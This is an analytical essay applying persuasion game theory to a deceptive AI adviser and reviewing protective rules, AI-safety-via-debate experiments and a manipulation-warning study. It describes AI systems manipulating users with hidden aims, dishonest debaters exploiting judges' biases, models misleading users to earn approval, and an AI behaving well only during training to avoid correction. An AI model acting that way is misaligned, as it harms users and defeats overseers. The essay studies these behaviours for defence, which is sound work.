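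True statements can also be manipulative. In one example, a person who wants to stop you from boarding a plane tells you about real recent crashes. A modeler could represent this as a selection of facts, a frame or an interpretation, and all three models would predict that you stay home.

### When a wrong model is good enough

A defender of these models can reply that a model only has to forecast behavior accurately, even if it is wrong about what happens in a person's mind. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) notes that economists often treat bias parameters as part of an "as-if" model, which describes how far people's updating departs from Bayes' rule without claiming to explain why.

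The reply is convincing when the forecast stays close to the data. If the adviser keeps sending one recommendation for a product that suits 30% of people, the neglectful, framed and keen models all predict the same sales under every scheme. Someone who only needs to know how many units to order can use whichever model is easiest to calculate.

The approach stops working when the forecast depends on something the models treat differently. Suppose the adviser mistakes framed users for neglectful ones. It sends an empty message followed by the weaker recommendation calculated earlier, and expects to sell to 87% of users. The recommendation leaves framed users' belief at 45%, too low for any of them to buy. Tang and Ho found that real people respond to evidence more gradually than this, so the actual shortfall would probably be smaller.

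Accurate sales forecasts also don't show whether users are harmed, because models that predict the same purchases can give different estimates of users' losses, such as 0.16 or zero. They are also unreliable for predicting the effect of a new rule, because a reminder that the product suits only 30% of people could change what framed users buy without affecting keen users' purchases.

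## Changing the rules of the game to protect the receiver

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes a list of research problems it wants solved. In one part of that list, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, AISI asks whether people who know that a misaligned AI is trying to deceive them could make it reveal more, for example by limiting the form its messages can take. It also asks how much the answer changes if people make errors or have limited powers of reasoning.

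In the adviser example, a limit on messages can raise the user's average gain from 0 to 0.3. But each rule restricts only some channels of influence, and some rules have much more support than others.

| Rule | What it is meant to stop | Theorem | Test on people with an AI sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sets a stricter standard in advance | Recommendations backed by weak evidence | Yes | None known |
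| Limits on what the adviser can say | Vague, false or repeated claims | Yes | None known |
| An adviser with less credibility | Hiding bad news | Yes | None known |
| Two AIs argue and a person judges | One-sided arguments | Yes, if the judge's systematic errors are small | Yes |
| Showing the same facts in two wordings | Framing | None known | None known |
| Retraining the adviser | The incentive to mislead | None known | None known |
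| Warnings about manipulative tactics | Hidden aims and tactics | None known | Yes |

### Setting a stricter standard in advance

Suppose the user decides beforehand to buy only if the chance that the product suits them is at least 75%, instead of 50%. The adviser then has to give better evidence, and its best scheme sells to 0.3/0.75, or 40%, of users. Out of 100 users, the 30 whom the product suits buy it, along with 10 others. The average gain rises from 0 to 0.2, and would be 0.3 if users insisted on certainty.

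The user has to stick to the standard, which is hard because a recommendation with a 60% chance of being right is worth following once it arrives. An adviser that expects the user to give in will go back to making recommendations that are right only half the time. A company can bind itself with a purchasing policy, and a person might use software that blocks the purchase. Binding isn't always necessary, though. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) reviews games with checkable evidence in which the receiver's best rule is also an equilibrium, so the receiver would follow it anyway.

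A strict standard can also hurt the user if the adviser can't meet it. Suppose the adviser's only evidence is a test that is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, the chance that the product suits the user is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. A user who requires 75% never buys and gains nothing, whereas an ordinary user would gain 0.1.

Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, look for the best rule when the receiver knows neither what the sender wants nor what evidence it can produce. They judge a rule by its worst case, the largest gap between what the receiver gets and what the receiver would have got with that knowledge. The best rule is always a *quota*, which fixes in advance how often the receiver will take each action. In their example, a chief executive announces that every division will lose 10% of its staff, regardless of the managers' evaluations. A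 manager who wants a large division can't protect its size by slanting the evaluations, so they might as well design evaluations that identify the right people to let go.

A user who considers many products could likewise decide to buy exactly 30% of them. An adviser that cared about the user even slightly would then reveal which products are suitable, and the user would gain 0.3. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the sender partly shares the receiver's goals, though it also has a bias of its own. But the adviser in the running example cares only about sales, so under a quota it is indifferent between telling the user everything and telling them nothing. If it says nothing, the user fills the quota at random and loses 0.12 on average.

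A slogan can undermine a standard that the user states as a belief. Suppose the user still requires a belief of 75%, but a slogan has raised their starting belief to 0.4. "Buy" then needs a likelihood ratio of only 4.5 to meet the standard, instead of 7. The table gives the user's average gain when the adviser uses its best scheme for each rule.

| User's belief after the slogan | Buys at 50% | Buys at 75% | Requires a likelihood ratio of 7 |
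|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (no slogan) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The 75% standard works against a weak slogan but fails completely against one strong enough to bring the user to 75% by itself. The rule in the last column avoids this problem by setting a standard for the evidence instead of the belief. The user buys only if the adviser is at least seven times as likely to say "buy" when the product is suitable as when it isn't. A slogan doesn't change that ratio, but the user has to know it, and an adviser that offers a slanted interpretation can mislead them about how strong the evidence is.

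### Limiting what the adviser can say

In the first section's example, an adviser that couldn't lie sold only to the 30% of users the product suited. That result depended on having only two states. Suppose instead that each product has a test score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and suits the user only if it scores above 70. The adviser knows the score and can say anything true about it.

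If the score is above 40, the adviser says "It scored above 40." Half of these products also score above 70, so the user faces an even chance and buys. An adviser whose product scored 90 has no reason to be more precise, since it makes the sale anyway, and one whose product scored 30 can't make the claim. So 60% of users buy and their average gain is zero, as in the standard game, although the adviser never lies and hasn't committed to anything.

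Titova and Zhang (2025) prove the general result in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. If the receiver chooses between two actions and the state can take a continuous range of values, the game has an equilibrium in which the sender does as well as with commitment. With only two states, the adviser has to choose at random which unsuitable products to recommend, and it won't do that without commitment. With a range of scores, it can use the cutoff at 40 instead of choosing at random.

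The game has another equilibrium, in which the user assumes the worst. This user takes "above 40" to mean 41, so the adviser has to say "above 70" to make a sale, and only suitable products sell. A ban on lying therefore protects users who are skeptical enough. A rule that requires the exact score protects the others too, and raises their average gain to 0.3. Here, limiting the form of the message makes the adviser reveal more.

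The answer to AISI's second question is less encouraging. In the two-state case, after a slogan has raised belief to 0.5, a user who treats silence as proof that the product is unsuitable still buys only suitable products and gains 0.3, but a user who reads nothing into silence stays at 0.5, buys every time and loses 0.4. To protect the second user, the rule has to cover the slogan as well as the claims. A fixed format, such as "Score: 62", leaves no room for slogans, repetition or a suggested interpretation. But it also removes the explanations that people consult an AI for, and whoever designs the format is choosing a frame.

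A regulator could instead set a minimum for how useful the adviser's information must be and let the adviser choose its form. *Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) gives mathematical tools for such problems. In one of its examples, a judge has time to listen to either the prosecutor or another source, so the prosecutor has to offer information worth at least as much to the judge as the other source's. Suppose the adviser's user could likewise consult the 80% accurate test instead, which is worth 0.1 to them. The adviser's information must then also be worth at least 0.1 to the user. Under the adviser's best scheme, users who hear "buy" are 60% confident that buying is right, and half of all users buy. In general, each extra 0.1 guaranteed to the user lowers the share of users who buy by 10 percentage points.

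Doval and Skreta also show that each constraint adds at most one to the number of different messages the sender needs, so these problems stay manageable. They assume that receivers update correctly. If users don't, and a regulator measured usefulness by asking them how much they expected to gain, a slogan could satisfy the rule.

A cap on the number of messages would protect users with correlation neglect, but it would also stop the truthful repetition that very stubborn users need.

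### Trusting the adviser less

A user can benefit when the adviser is less credible. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows this with an example in which a political leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure that it is bad, and 1 otherwise. The leader commissions a report from the central bank and decides what kind it will be.

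If the bank is fully independent, the leader's best report is equally likely to leave the firm 75% or 25% sure of a good economy. The firm invests 1.5 on average and expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report.

Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the leader secretly controls what the bank says. The old report no longer persuades the firm to invest 2, because the good news may come from the leader. To restore the bank's credibility, the leader commissions a report that reveals everything. The firm hears good news two thirds of the time, is 75% sure that it is true, and invests 2. The rest of the time it knows the economy is bad and invests nothing. Its expected profit rises to 1/3. But if the chance of interference is any higher, even a fully revealing report can't make the firm 75% sure. The leader then gives up on informing the firm, and the firm's expected profit drops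 back to 1/4.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a loss of credibility can help the receiver when a fully credible sender would have kept some bad news vague. The adviser in the running example has no vague bad news to clarify, because "don't buy" already means that the product is unsuitable. Suppose the adviser follows its announced scheme with some probability and otherwise just says "buy". The user gains nothing, whatever the probability. If it is at least 4/7, the adviser can compensate by announcing a more honest scheme and still sell to 60% of users. If it is lower, nobody buys.

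The firm benefits only because it knows how likely interference is. If the adviser announces its usual scheme but ignores it a third of the time, and users don't suspect this, 73% of them buy and they lose 0.13 on average.

Users could check on the adviser if it had to publish how often it says "buy". *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies receivers who see such a figure but not the scheme behind it. If the published rate is 60% and the product suits 30% of people, users can work out that at most half of the recommendations are right. An adviser that recommended the product to everyone would have to publish 100%, and informed users would ignore its advice. Publication therefore saves trusting users from an average loss of 0.4, but it doesn't raise their gain above zero, because the adviser's best scheme passes the check. In markets with adverse selection, where sellers are keenest to sell their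 worst goods, the same check rules out credible persuasion.

Advisers can also run extra tests in private and show only the good results. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows that this ability can hurt the sender. If the sender would be tempted to hide results, and the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run, the sender does worse in every equilibrium than it would with commitment. This result depends on the details of the game. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes a game in which the sender also chooses which results to disclose, yet the receiver ends up with the same beliefs as under commitment.

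### Two AIs and a human judge

Senders with opposing interests can constrain each other. As Bergemann and colleagues report, Luo and Gao proved in 2024 that several senders will reveal everything to a receiver who commits in advance to punishing vagueness. Their result requires that the receiver know what each sender wants and that every sender be able to produce any evidence.

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes having two equally capable AIs argue for different answers while a person, who may know much less, picks the winner. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, AIs trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

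According to AISI's *Cognitive Science*, human trials at OpenAI in 2020 showed that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or by building long arguments whose flaws were too hard to find. Theorists have since proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. This is meant to address the problem of long arguments, but AISI says that nobody has tested it with people.

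The theory allows for judges who make random mistakes, because these average out over many rounds of training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies systematic error as the danger, for example when a claim exploits people's biases or emotions. Its argument that debate is safe requires a limit on this kind of error, but it does not settle how low that limit has to be.

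*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one such error. The researchers had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. Both debaters worked from the same facts. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias by using jargon, logical fallacies, greater length or an early anchor. Sometimes they did this for the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes for the other side. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

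The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had moved at least one of six AI judges toward the rewritten side and none away from it, so the figure applies to selected rhetoric, not typical rhetoric. The longer versions also included an extra supporting reason, so they changed content as well as style.

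People who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This apparent bias is larger than any of the others, but there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the two in which the truthful side went first may have been easier.

Debate can still work despite an 8.6-point bias. Suppose a judge picks the truthful side 58% of the time when both sides argue plainly, and a rhetorical trick is worth 9 points. If only the liar uses the trick, the liar wins 51% of debates. If both sides use it, the effects may cancel and the truthful side still wins 58%, although training has taught both AIs to manipulate the judge. A bias that helps only the false side is a greater threat to the guarantee. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the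 receiver's preference for well-fitting stories is often such a bias, and competition can leave the receiver with only their prior beliefs.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) offers more hopeful evidence from five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and others questioned a single AI that argued for one statement. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

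Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after talking to the single AI. The comparison somewhat favors debate, because the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. They finished less than eight points above 50%. When Carro and colleagues combined the answers of several people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate first didn't help.

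AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but cut that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. If three judges are each right two thirds of the time, their majority is right 74% of the time when they err independently, but only 67% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Diversity is hard to get from AIs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 in juries of copies of one Qwen3 model, and that mixing models from different families didn't make the errors independent. A developer who treated these votes as independent would be showing correlation neglect.

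### Showing the same facts in two wordings

A person whose choice might depend on the wording could ask to see both versions. In the disease problem, an adviser would then say how many people would live and how many would die under each program. The person buys a product or picks a program only if they would make the same choice under either description.

In the order form example, a box already ticked for "buy" lowered the user's threshold from 50% to 40%. A box ticked for "don't buy" would raise it to 60%. If a sale requires the user to choose "buy" on both forms, the adviser has to meet the higher threshold. It then sells to 50% of users, and users gain 0.1 on average instead of losing 0.15. A stronger default effect would protect them more.

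This calculation assumes that people answer the second version independently of the first. They may instead remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, in which case whoever chooses the order still has influence. An adviser that writes both versions could also make the second one weak. And a user whose answers differ learns that the wording affects them, but not which answer to trust.

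The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that rhetoric swayed the judges of their debates even though the other side could reply. They therefore doubt that a similar proposal, in which an AI shows its users competing arguments, would be enough. But their debaters each presented a different case, and nobody seems to have tested whether showing people the same facts in two wordings reduces an AI's influence.

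### Changing what the adviser wants

AISI points out that an AI differs from the senders in most economic models because developers can change its objective in response to what it does. In the adviser example, training could subtract a penalty from the adviser's reward whenever it sells an unsuitable product. A penalty below 1 doesn't change the adviser's behavior, because an unsuitable sale still increases its reward. If the penalty is above 1, the adviser does best by selling only to the 30% of users whom the product suits.

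In theory, this penalty works against every channel at once, because an adviser with no incentive to sell someone the wrong product has no use for a slogan or a false interpretation that would bring about the sale. But the trainer has to find out which products were unsuitable. If audits catch only one bad sale in ten, the penalty has to be above 10. If the trainer relies on users' approval instead, the adviser can earn its reward by misleading those users, as Williams and Carroll's models learned to do.

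An AI that knows it is in training may also behave well only to avoid having its objective changed. AISI asks how this would affect debate, but gives no answer. Developers who see such an AI behave honestly during an audit learn little about how it behaves with users.

### Warning the user

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested warnings that appear during a conversation. They asked 488 people in the United States to get advice from a chatbot on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing the person toward risky decisions, and a list of manipulative tactics to choose from. About half the participants used an interface called DISARM.

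After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM told these participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each suspect reply labelled the pressure it used as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click to highlight the passage and read an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim. They could also open a summary of the whole conversation.

Participants rated a belief related to the topic from 0 to 100 before and after talking with the chatbot. Those who received no warnings moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, while those who received warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Warned participants also had less trust in the chatbot's good intentions (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0). However, only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance.

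Smith and colleagues tested all the features together, so a single sentence saying that the chatbot could be manipulative might have caused most of the effect. DISARM also revealed the chatbot's aim. A Bayesian who had wrongly trusted the chatbot would change their mind on learning its aim, so the result doesn't show that the warnings corrected a bias. Barron and Fries found no improvement when they told investors exactly what their adviser stood to gain, but they measured how close people came to the truth, while Smith and colleagues measured only how far people moved toward a harmful aim.

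The labels came from the chatbot itself, which had to write down its tactic and aim before each reply. A regulator or a rival company wouldn't have access to such a plan, and a deceptive AI might not write an honest one. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with either.

Every participant also talked to a manipulative chatbot, so a warning that made people ignore all AI advice would have looked just as successful. In the adviser example, ignoring an adviser that secretly recommends the product to everyone leaves a trusting user 0.4 better off on average, while ignoring an honest one leaves them 0.3 worse off. Such a warning would help users on average only if more than three in seven advisers were dishonest.
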